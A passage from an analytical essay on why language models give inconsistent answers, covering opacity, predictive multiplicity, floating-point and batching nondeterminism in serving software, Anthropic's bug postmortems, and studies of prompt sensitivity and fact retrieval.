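| Opaque | A frozen network, run deterministically on one fixed prompt | A chatbot that samples its replies |

A council with too few flats might announce that families with children get priority and that a coin toss settles ties. Anyone can understand this rule, yet two identical applications may get different results. A neural network whose weights no longer change can be consistent but opaque. With greedy decoding and software that repeats its arithmetic exactly, it gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, but nobody can say why it gives that reply. A chatbot can be both opaque and inconsistent, but when it answers the same prompt differently, the cause may be the random draw, which is one of the few steps people understand well.

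One fixed prompt is an easy test, but opacity and inconsistency can also occur separately when the wording changes. A primitive housing chatbot might follow two published rules, replying "no" if the question contains the word "keep" and "yes" if it contains "deduction". It would give the tenant and her landlord contradictory answers about the faded paint, and the reason would be easy to see. The lender's secret formula, if it uses only income and debts, gives an applicant the same score however she words her covering letter. People are partly opaque too. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people have no access to many of their own brain processes, even when they can track the inputs and outputs. For example, most people recognise a friend's face every day without being able to explain how.

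These cases show that opacity is neither necessary nor sufficient for inconsistency, but they don't rule it out as a cause. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, and it still causes lung cancer. The test of a cause is whether changing it, and nothing else, changes the effect. The argument therefore depends on the third step, which applies this test. Quitting smoking lowers the risk of lung cancer, but publishing a formula doesn't change the scores it produces.

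The first step is easier to dispute. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" both for properties of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who want to know about them. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limitations of inquirers. If opacity is a property of the system, it could affect the outputs. But then anyone who blames it for contradictions should name the property, such as the sheer number of steps or the way a network stores information, so that others can test whether it produces them. Beisbart, in *Opacity thought through* (2021), takes a position in between. He holds that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, though the source of that difficulty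 may lie in the system.

People who say that a chatbot contradicts itself "because it is a black box" often mean only that opacity hides the cause, and the argument doesn't affect that more modest claim. Suppose the operator edited the system prompt between the tenant's two questions. The edit caused the disagreement, and opacity hid the edit from her. If she saw the server's log, she would know why the answers differed, but they would still differ. One can tell the two claims apart by imagining that the inquirer learns every relevant step and then does nothing. If the answers would disagree just as much as before, opacity only hid the cause.

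### Equally good models that disagree

Models that people can read from top to bottom often disagree with each other, which suggests that opacity is not what causes disagreement. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when the same data can support several models that are about equally accurate but make conflicting predictions about individual cases. It is related to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

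Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, illustrate it with 100 cases that have two yes-or-no features, here called A and B. There are 25 cases of each possible kind, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. Marx and colleagues allow only linear models, which here answer "yes" if the weighted total passes a threshold. Four such models tie for the best score, and each amounts to a rule of a few words:

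| Features present | Right answer | "A or B" | "B without A" | "A without B" | "Not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| B only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Every rule is right about 75 cases. Any two of them disagree about 50, and no case gets the same answer from all four.

Marx and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real data, using the rearrest records that ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS. They first found the linear model with the lowest possible error on the training data, which was 32.7%. They then searched all the linear models whose error was at most one percentage point higher. Discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that would change if a court swapped the best model for a single rival, was 17%. Ambiguity, the share of people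 for whom at least one rival gives the opposite prediction, was 44%. Across eight datasets on rearrests and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent crime, it affected 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people.

Each of these models is a list of points that a clerk could add up, so none is a black box. The best model adds 0.5 points if a person is 25 or younger, and another model with exactly the same error adds 10.3. For one person in the data, the best model predicts another arrest and the other model does not. A lawyer could read both lists in a minute and see how each model reached its result, but she could not tell from them which prediction to believe.

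There is a limit to how far such models can disagree:

δ ≤ 2R + ε

Here δ is the discrepancy, R is the error rate of the best model, and ε is how much worse a rival may be. Wherever two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed the two models' combined errors. In the toy example, R is 25% and ε is zero, and the rules reach the limit of 50% exactly. The same reasoning applies to language models on questions with one right answer, so two models that each get 95% right can disagree on at most 10% of them. The formula doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the models.

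Predictive multiplicity is an unusual kind of inconsistency because each model on its own always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbot users encounter it mainly when the developer replaces the model, but it arises wherever an organisation could just as well have used a different one. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that this makes it unclear what to do when people can take only one action. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that in medicine, some patients' predictions depend on the random seed used in training. Räz (2024) notes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that people who want a decision explained often ask what they would have to change about themselves to get a different one from the same model. They can also ask why the organisation used this model and not another that might have produced a different decision,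 but inspecting the model cannot answer that question, however readable it is.

### A common cause

Even so, it may seem suspicious that the systems people understand least are the ones that contradict themselves so strangely. Perhaps the way language models compute makes them both opaque and inconsistent, just as low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and storms.

The contradictions might come from how a language model stores what it learns. Nobody writes in a rule that landlords must bear the cost of faded paint. What the model learns about deposits during training is spread across many weights that are also used for other things. Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* that this contributes to opacity, since even scientists who know all the weights can't easily match the activity of the neurons to features they recognise in the data. With no single entry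 for the rule on faded paint, the model might also use one set of learned associations to answer the tenant and another to answer the landlord, and so contradict itself.

This is plausible, but spreading information out could just as well make a model more consistent. A network may treat "keep my deposit" and "make a deduction" as similar because they occur in similar texts, whereas the two-rule chatbot treats them as unrelated. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard examines five common properties of networks and two kinds of opacity, and argues that each kind stems from only one of the properties. If that is correct, one would have to show that the property behind the opacity also produces the contradictions, not just that neural networks are both opaque and inconsistent.

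Researchers could test this by training pairs of models on the same data, to the same accuracy, that differ only in how spread out their internal representations are, then counting contradictions between their answers to reworded questions. Steerling-8B, which has a layer of named concepts, might be a place to start, provided that the comparison model was otherwise trained the same way. Fewer contradictions in the more readable models would support the idea that spread-out representations cause both opacity and inconsistency. If the number of contradictions depended only on accuracy, that would be evidence against it. Even if the idea is right, opacity would be a side effect, so learning to read an existing network would not make it more consistent.

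### Faults that last because nobody finds them

Opacity is a better explanation of why inconsistency persists. Creel argues that transparency helps people detect faults. For example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and by comparing the results discovered coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. In another example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes that hang from balloons, corrupting the data. Studying the algorithm and the code would not reveal this fault, because it occurs only when the program runs.

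In such cases, opacity does affect outputs indirectly, because engineers don't repair a fault they can't find and the system keeps giving inconsistent answers. This is compatible with the short argument, which is only that knowledge changes nothing *by itself*. It is probably the best case for blaming opacity, although here opacity only prolongs an inconsistency that began for another reason.

The case depends on whether people need to understand a disagreement to remove it, and sometimes they don't. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) reconciles a collection of accurate models that disagree by editing their predictions. Its most effective method starts with the two models that disagree most on a set of cases with known answers. It finds the cases where one model's probability exceeds the other's by more than a set margin, checks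 which model does worse on them, and moves that model's predictions towards the right answers and the collection's average. It then makes the same correction to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction, and moves on to other pairs. The method uses only predictions and known answers, so it works just as well on models that nobody can read. Across several datasets it reduced disagreement substantially, often to nearly zero, while the models remained competitive in accuracy.

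This doesn't settle the matter for chatbots. Haghighat and colleagues worked with yes-or-no predictions and needed an answer key, and no one has a key to everything tenants might ask. Reconciling pairs also doesn't fix mistakes all the models share, because those never show up as disagreement. In the cosmology example, the scientists presumably had to read the code to correct it, but they knew to look because they had compared outputs.

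A direct test would ask two teams to fix the same inconsistent language model on the same budget. One team would get the weights, the activations and the best interpretability tools, and the other would get only prompts and replies. If the team with access left clearly fewer contradictions on questions neither team had seen, that would mean opacity had been making the contradictions harder to remove. The benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, in which simpler methods often controlled models better, suggests that the advantage of access may so far be small, though controlling a model is not quite the same as making it consistent.

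### Whether readable models are easier to make consistent

Readable models may disagree with each other and still be easier to fix. Anyone who reads the two-rule chatbot can see that "keep" and "deduction" clash, merge the rules, and confirm that no other clash remains. Researchers can also measure exactly how much simple models disagree. Marx and colleagues used optimisation software that can search every possible linear model, and on the COMPAS data they found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. When they instead trained 1,100 models in a more ordinary way, they found only 10% and 7%. Haghighat and colleagues mention that others have listed the complete set of good models for small decision trees. Neither kind of exhaustive search is possible for large language models.

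However, restricting models to simple ones can create disagreement. The four rules in the toy example conflict only because Marx and colleagues required the rules to be linear. The rule "exactly one feature" is easy to read and gets all 100 cases right, but it isn't linear. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* notes that models which are right more often necessarily agree more often, so if a readable format reduces accuracy, it may also reduce consistency. Haghighat and colleagues, including Rudin, first reconcile the predictions and then train a single interpretable model to reproduce the result, rather than relying on readability to produce agreement.

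For language models, readability helps if it makes repairs hold up better. Suppose engineers spend the same effort correcting the contradiction about faded paint in an ordinary model and in an equally accurate one with readable concepts. Readability helps if the correction in the readable model carries over more often to new wordings, such as a tenant writing "bleached by the sun", and does less damage to the model's other answers.

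## Randomness and arithmetic in the serving software

Some contradictions come from the software that runs the network, so reading the weights would not reveal their cause. If the chatbot receives exactly the same input twice and answers the tenant's question with a no and then a yes, the likely cause is sampling. If the model gives "No" a 70% probability of being the first word of its reply and "Yes" a 30% probability, two replies will start differently 42% of the time.

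Greedy decoding would prevent this, but users often can't select it. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, AWS's documentation for one of Anthropic's 2026 models, the model accepts only a temperature of 1. An error message in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows the same restriction for a GPT-5 model.

A fixed seed makes the random draw repeatable, but not the arithmetic before it, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. In their refund example, looking up the order had a probability of 0.6370. One way to sample is to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the order if the number is below 0.6370. Suppose the seed always produces 0.6368. If a rounding difference lowers the probability to 0.6366, the system will escalate the case instead, even though the request and the seed are the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that small numerical differences can change sampled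 text in this way. They can also change greedy text, which is generated without a random draw.

### The order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The AI company Thinking Machines gives an example in which numbers keep only three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which the computer must round to 1,250.

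Because of this rounding, the order of addition matters. Take 1,230 + 4 + 4, again with three digits. Adding the first 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Language models commonly use a format called BF16, which keeps between two and three digits. FP32 keeps about seven but takes up twice as much memory. A network adds up thousands of products at a time, layer after layer, so there are many chances for the order to change the result.

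Sources disagree about why the order changes from one run to the next. A popular explanation is that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, has many cores working at once, and the order depends on which finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this explanation. Thinking Machines says that some GPU programs do behave this way, but not the ones a language model normally uses to compute its logits. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same numbers every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would also produce the same outputs.

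### Other people's traffic

However, the set of requests keeps changing because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch. For each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, the GPU runs a small program called a kernel, and the best way to divide the work depends on the batch size. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

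The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so the tenant might get one answer at a busy time of day and another at night, even with greedy decoding. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the numerical differences come from how the software carries out a request's own sums, not from the contents of the other requests in the batch.

A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for a request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Most kernels are not batch-invariant, so a server can be deterministic and still seem random to its users. The other requests are part of the server's input, but users cannot see them, so they lack what Creel calls run transparency.

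Thinking Machines tested how much this matters with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When Thinking Machines repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

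Changing the kernels removed the variation, which is strong evidence for the explanation. It is weaker evidence of how often users get contradictory answers. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are right, and a test that compared meanings would count them as agreeing.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports similar results for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. The developers built on the kernels from Thinking Machines and tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with three implementations of attention. The table gives the number of different outputs in 50 trials.

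| Attention software | One prompt, varying batch size | Three prompts in mixed batches | Prompts cut from one text at four lengths | Every test in deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 4 | 3, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 18, 2 | 1 |
| FlashAttention 3 | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 10, 1 | 1 |
| Triton | 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 13, 2 | 1 |

SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature 0. It uses a separate seed for each request, so the same prompt and seed always produce the same text.

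The type and number of GPUs can also affect rounding. Yuan and colleagues ran models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs at a time and three batch sizes, and found that all three factors affected the probabilities. Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same output on another type of chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues fixed the order of addition so that it depends only on the shape of the calculation. The network's linear layers, which do most of its matrix multiplication, then gave identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

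### Near-ties

Rounding differences are tiny, so they can change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. If "No" has a logit of 5.01 and "Yes" has 5.00, rounding that lowers the first by 0.02 brings it to 4.99, and "Yes" wins. If "No" had started at 7.00, it would drop to 6.98 and still win easily. In general, if rounding can move each logit by at most ε, the top two can swap only when the gap between them is no more than 2ε. Tokens that close were almost equally likely before rounding. With only these two candidates, logits of 5.01 and 5.00 mean probabilities of 50.2% and 49.8%.

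Yuan and colleagues report two runs that answered the same question differently. Where the answers first differed, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested how closely swaps depend on the gap. A small Qwen model processed the same texts one at a time and then in batches of 32, using a 16-bit format somewhat more precise than BF16. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all among the 1,405 where the gap was below 0.05. It did not change at any of the 8,166 positions where the gap was 2 or more. Processing the texts one at a time again changed nothing, which confirms that batching caused the changes.

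In a separate comparison of number formats on one GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 swaps with BF16, 45 with the more precise 16-bit format and none with FP32. They also found that some combinations of text length and batch size happen to cause no differences. With texts of 512 tokens, the model's results were the same at all three batch sizes they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 changed the gap at more than half of the positions. A developer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

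Swaps are rare at any one step. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five open models on maths and programming tasks, counting only up to the first difference in each text. But at a rate of 0.5%, about 92% of 500-token replies would contain at least one swap if every step were equally at risk.

One swapped token is enough to make two answers diverge, because every later token depends on it. Once one run has "Queens" and another has "New", even perfect arithmetic from then on would not make them match again. Gond and colleagues had a Llama model answer 350 requests, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no matching stretch before the next one.

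Chu and colleagues found no gradual build-up of small errors before the text changed. They examined the numbers that a model stores for each token so that its attention heads can use them later. These numbers differed from those in a deterministic run by a small, steady amount until the first changed token, where the difference in one Llama model jumped to more than 40 times its earlier level. In four of the models, correcting only the steps at which a token had changed restored the whole text. This took on average between 0.93 and 2.35 corrections per text.

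Long answers are the most likely to vary. Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before its answer, on 500 maths problems in twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. With greedy decoding, the model's text differed between combinations on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32. The model's accuracy on this test varied by about one percentage point (standard deviation), so most of the differences must have cancelled out or not changed the final answer. On a competition exam, the same model's accuracy varied by nine points, but that exam has only 30 problems, so a single answer is worth more than three points.

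### The price of identical answers

Engineers know how to remove these differences, but most services still have them, mainly because removing them makes the software slower. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B in 26 seconds using the standard version of vLLM, another open-source serving program. Its first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% with two of its three attention implementations, but still recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and work that has to be reproducible. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta version that operators have to switch on and that may reduce performance.

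Deterministic serving also slows down requests that don't need it. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven ordinary requests together, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, the entire batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates text the fast way, then recomputes the tokens in fixed-size blocks and rolls back if it finds a difference. More than half of the requests never need a correction.

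Chu and colleagues check even less by recomputing a token only if the top two logits are nearly tied, with a gap below a threshold. For one Llama model, they checked 18.56% of steps, and the outputs were fully deterministic on their tests. A reasoning model had so many near-ties that they had to check about half of its steps.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried instead to remove near-ties by training a small model with a penalty whenever its top two logits were too close. With this penalty, 38.1% of answers changed with batching, compared with 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the model also got fewer school maths problems right, 33.1% instead of 35.9%. Training made swaps rarer, but those that remained happened at gaps as large as before.

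Gond and colleagues think that audits and software tests need identical answers but that creative work benefits from variety. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether.

### Bugs that look like randomness

Sampling and batching produce varied answers even when everything works as intended, and faults in the serving software can look much the same to a user. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. It found three bugs, all in the infrastructure that runs the models, and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

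From 5 August, the first bug sent some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for texts of up to a million tokens. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic misdirected many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The bug was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

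The second bug was a configuration error that Anthropic introduced on 25 August to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The third involved rounding. Anthropic's models computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to FP32 to save time. Steps that should have ranked tokens identically then ranked them differently, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the list. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had masked a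 fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

This fault was very hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models. The company replaced the shortcut with an exact search, which was slightly less efficient. It did not publish the share of requests that the second and third bugs affected.

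Anthropic's usual tests missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may hardly change. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not sent in as feedback. The engineers needed those conversations to reproduce the faults. The three bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the notice on Claude's public status page, told users on 12 September that the company had found the causes, but Anthropic did not explain them until 17 September.

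Something similar happened in 2026, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, blames three separate changes, this time in the product built around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
- On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the update went on deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices.
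- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final responses to 100 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance with this prompt.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

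In both years, engineers found the causes by studying user reports, reproducing failures, reading ordinary code and undoing recent changes, without needing to know what any of the weights meant. The opacity that mattered was that customers could not find out how a company was running its servers, although the company knew or could find out. Even a complete explanation of Claude's weights would not have helped a customer discover that her request had gone to the wrong server.

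*Beyond Reproducibility* suggests that an outside auditor might be able to infer batch sizes or types of hardware by sending the same query repeatedly and comparing the outputs. But that takes expertise and a lot of queries. The tenant with two contradictory answers about faded paint can't tell whether a random draw, a busy server or a bug caused the difference.

### What determinism leaves untouched

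A service that removed all these sources of variation could still repeat a wrong answer every time. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) notes that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". The service could also hide near-ties. If "No" has a logit of 5.01 and "Yes" has 5.00, greedy decoding with deterministic software will always choose "No", and the tenant will never find out that "Yes" scored almost as high. Developers could warn her by flagging answers that depended on a near-tie.

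Determinism also does not explain why the two answers were so close. Rounding can decide between "No" and "Yes", but the weights and the prompt are what make their logits nearly equal. Explaining why the model does not clearly favor either answer about faded paint requires examining the network itself, because server logs do not contain that information.

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same output only for the same input. The tenant and her landlord can still get contradictory answers because they word their questions differently.

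## Why wording and context change the answer

The tenant asks whether her landlord can "keep" her deposit, and the landlord asks whether he may "make a deduction". The different words produce different activations, as with the reworded refund request, so a model with the same weights can give different answers even under greedy decoding.

The same thing can happen to a learned fact, such as Einstein's birth year, which the model gives as 1879 when asked directly and as 1897 in a biography. If an MLP layer works like a memory, it adds its stored numbers in proportion to the strength of the pattern it detects. Suppose the pattern for Einstein's birth has a strength of 1.8 after the direct question and gives 1879 a logit of 1.8, while other parts of the network give 1897 a logit of 1.0. The model answers 1879 because it has the higher logit. In a biography, the surrounding text might reduce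 the pattern's strength to 0.7, which lowers the logit for 1879 to 0.7. The model then answers 1897, even though the correct year is still stored in its weights.

### Facts that a model stores but does not retrieve

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it fails to retrieve. To test storage, they gave the model the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing piece. To test retrieval, they removed the article and asked four questions, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. For example, one can ask where Oasis played their first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to get each question right in more than half of its gradable answers.

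GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to retrieve 26–34%. Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but retrieved only 63.3% of those it had stored, compared with 84.6% for the most-visited pages. Reversing the question also lowered GPT-5's retrieval rate from 82.9% to 74%. With multiple-choice options, though, reversed questions were generally no harder than the originals, so the models had apparently stored the link in both directions.

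Small changes of phrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This could be consistent with the rest of this section because the tests compared overall performance, which would stay the same if a rewording helped with one fact and hurt with another. Still, the result suggests that the direction of a question and the text around it matter more for retrieval than the choice between two clear phrasings.

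With a chain of thought, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but failed to retrieve without one. Yang and colleagues found that open reasoning models told to skip or shorten their reasoning gave different answers more often when the setting changed, for instance from an open question to a multiple-choice one.

### Typos, separators and strict marking

Changing a prompt can lower a model's score even when the question stays the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of standard tests and checked that the correct answers had not changed. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst change of each type on six multiple-choice tests.

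| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made its results worse. The results may understate the harm from paraphrasing, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 write a chain of thought made it more accurate but hardly less sensitive to wording. Its average drop under three of the most damaging word changes shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

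An average drop understates how often individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split up the variance. If p_i is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, then:

Var(Y) = Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term on the right side of the equation reflects some questions being harder than others, and the second reflects changes in wording. Suppose a model answers two questions in ten versions each and gets half of the answers correct. If it always gets one question correct and the other wrong, none of the variance comes from wording. If it gets each question correct in five versions, all of the variance comes from wording. In the real tests, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the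 commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so some of the changes could have come from sampling or the server.

Marking can also make a model look inconsistent. Software that expects the letter "B" may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote it out in words. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and compared rigid marking with marking by another language model. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a science test had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points with rigid marking, but only half a point when a language model did the marking. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) likewise found that differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether software could read the answer.

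Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts comes largely from how answers are marked, but their own check with human markers supports a weaker conclusion. For 73% of questions, the answers were all right or all wrong across the twelve templates, so for the other 27% at least one template changed the result. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, that share was 48%.

Changing even one character in a prompt can change a model's answers. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 78.6% on the multiple-choice test MMLU with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". Strict marking may explain part of this gap. In open models, Su and colleagues also found that good separators coincided with more attention to the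 tokens needed for the answer. This could plausibly be how the separator affects the score, but a new separator changes many other activations as well.

### Short questions and long answers

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) studied failures like the one with Einstein's birth year. An OpenAI model wrote five short questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. For each topic, a longer prompt asked for all five facts at once. For the Punic Wars, the five facts were when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted altogether, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion weights answered both kinds of prompt with greedy decoding, and a Google model marked the answers.

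For question k, S_k is 1 if the short answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and L_k is the same for the long answer. With N questions, the scores are:

F_S = (1/N) Σ S_k

F_L = (1/N) Σ L_k

Align = (1/N) Σ I{S_k = L_k}

F_S and F_L are the accuracies of the short and long answers. I{S_k = L_k} is 1 if both answers are right or both are wrong, and 0 otherwise, so Align is the share of questions on which the short and long answers match in correctness.

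Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign that this level of consistency is built into modern language models and doesn't improve with size.

The numbers do not quite support that. The paper also reports a signed score, which is +1 when both answers are right, −1 when both are wrong and 0 when only one is right. For each question this equals S_k + L_k − 1, so the average is F_S + F_L − 1. The models' signed scores ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, so their average accuracy over the two formats ranged from 49.5% to 24.5%. A model that is right 24.5% of the time in each format would have an alignment of about 63% by chance, because it would usually be wrong in both. For a model at 49.5%, chance gives only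 50%. An alignment of 75% is therefore much better evidence of consistency in the more accurate model.

Two answers also count as aligned when both are wrong, even if they contradict each other. In one illustration, a model dates the First Punic War to "264 to 243 BCE" in the short answer and "264 to 241 AD" in the long one. Such pairs make the models look more consistent than they are. Errors by the automatic marker could make them look less consistent than they are, by creating false mismatches. The marker disagreed with a human on 8% of the short answers and about 5% of the long ones.

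In long answers, accuracy averaged over the models fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests gradually impairs retrieval. But 51.3% is higher than most models scored on the short questions overall, so the first questions may have been easier. Shuffling the five requests would show how much of the decline comes from position.

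Right and wrong answers also came in runs. The next answer was right about 30% of the time after a wrong answer, 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and 57% after four right answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum and connect it with "snowballing", in which a model adds false statements to justify an earlier one. Snowballing is plausible because each token depends on the ones before it.

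However, runs of right or wrong answers would appear even if no answer affected the next. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, with every answer independent of the others. A reply that starts with four right answers is almost certainly about a popular topic, so the fifth answer will be right about 60% of the time. A reply that starts with three wrong answers is probably about an obscure topic, and its fourth answer will be right 24% of the time. These figures are very close to those in the study. Researchers could test whether one error causes more by planting a wrong fact in half of the replies on each topic and comparing what follows.

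The length of an answer affects the values a model expresses as well as the facts it states. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the value preferences that five open models expressed in short answers and in long ones.

### Which components the two answers depend on

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also looked inside four Qwen models with about 1 to 4 billion weights. For each model, they chose 30 facts that it got right in both formats and 30 that it got right in only one, which gave 240 pairs of answers. This leaves out facts that a model got wrong in both formats, so the problem with the two Punic War dates does not arise.

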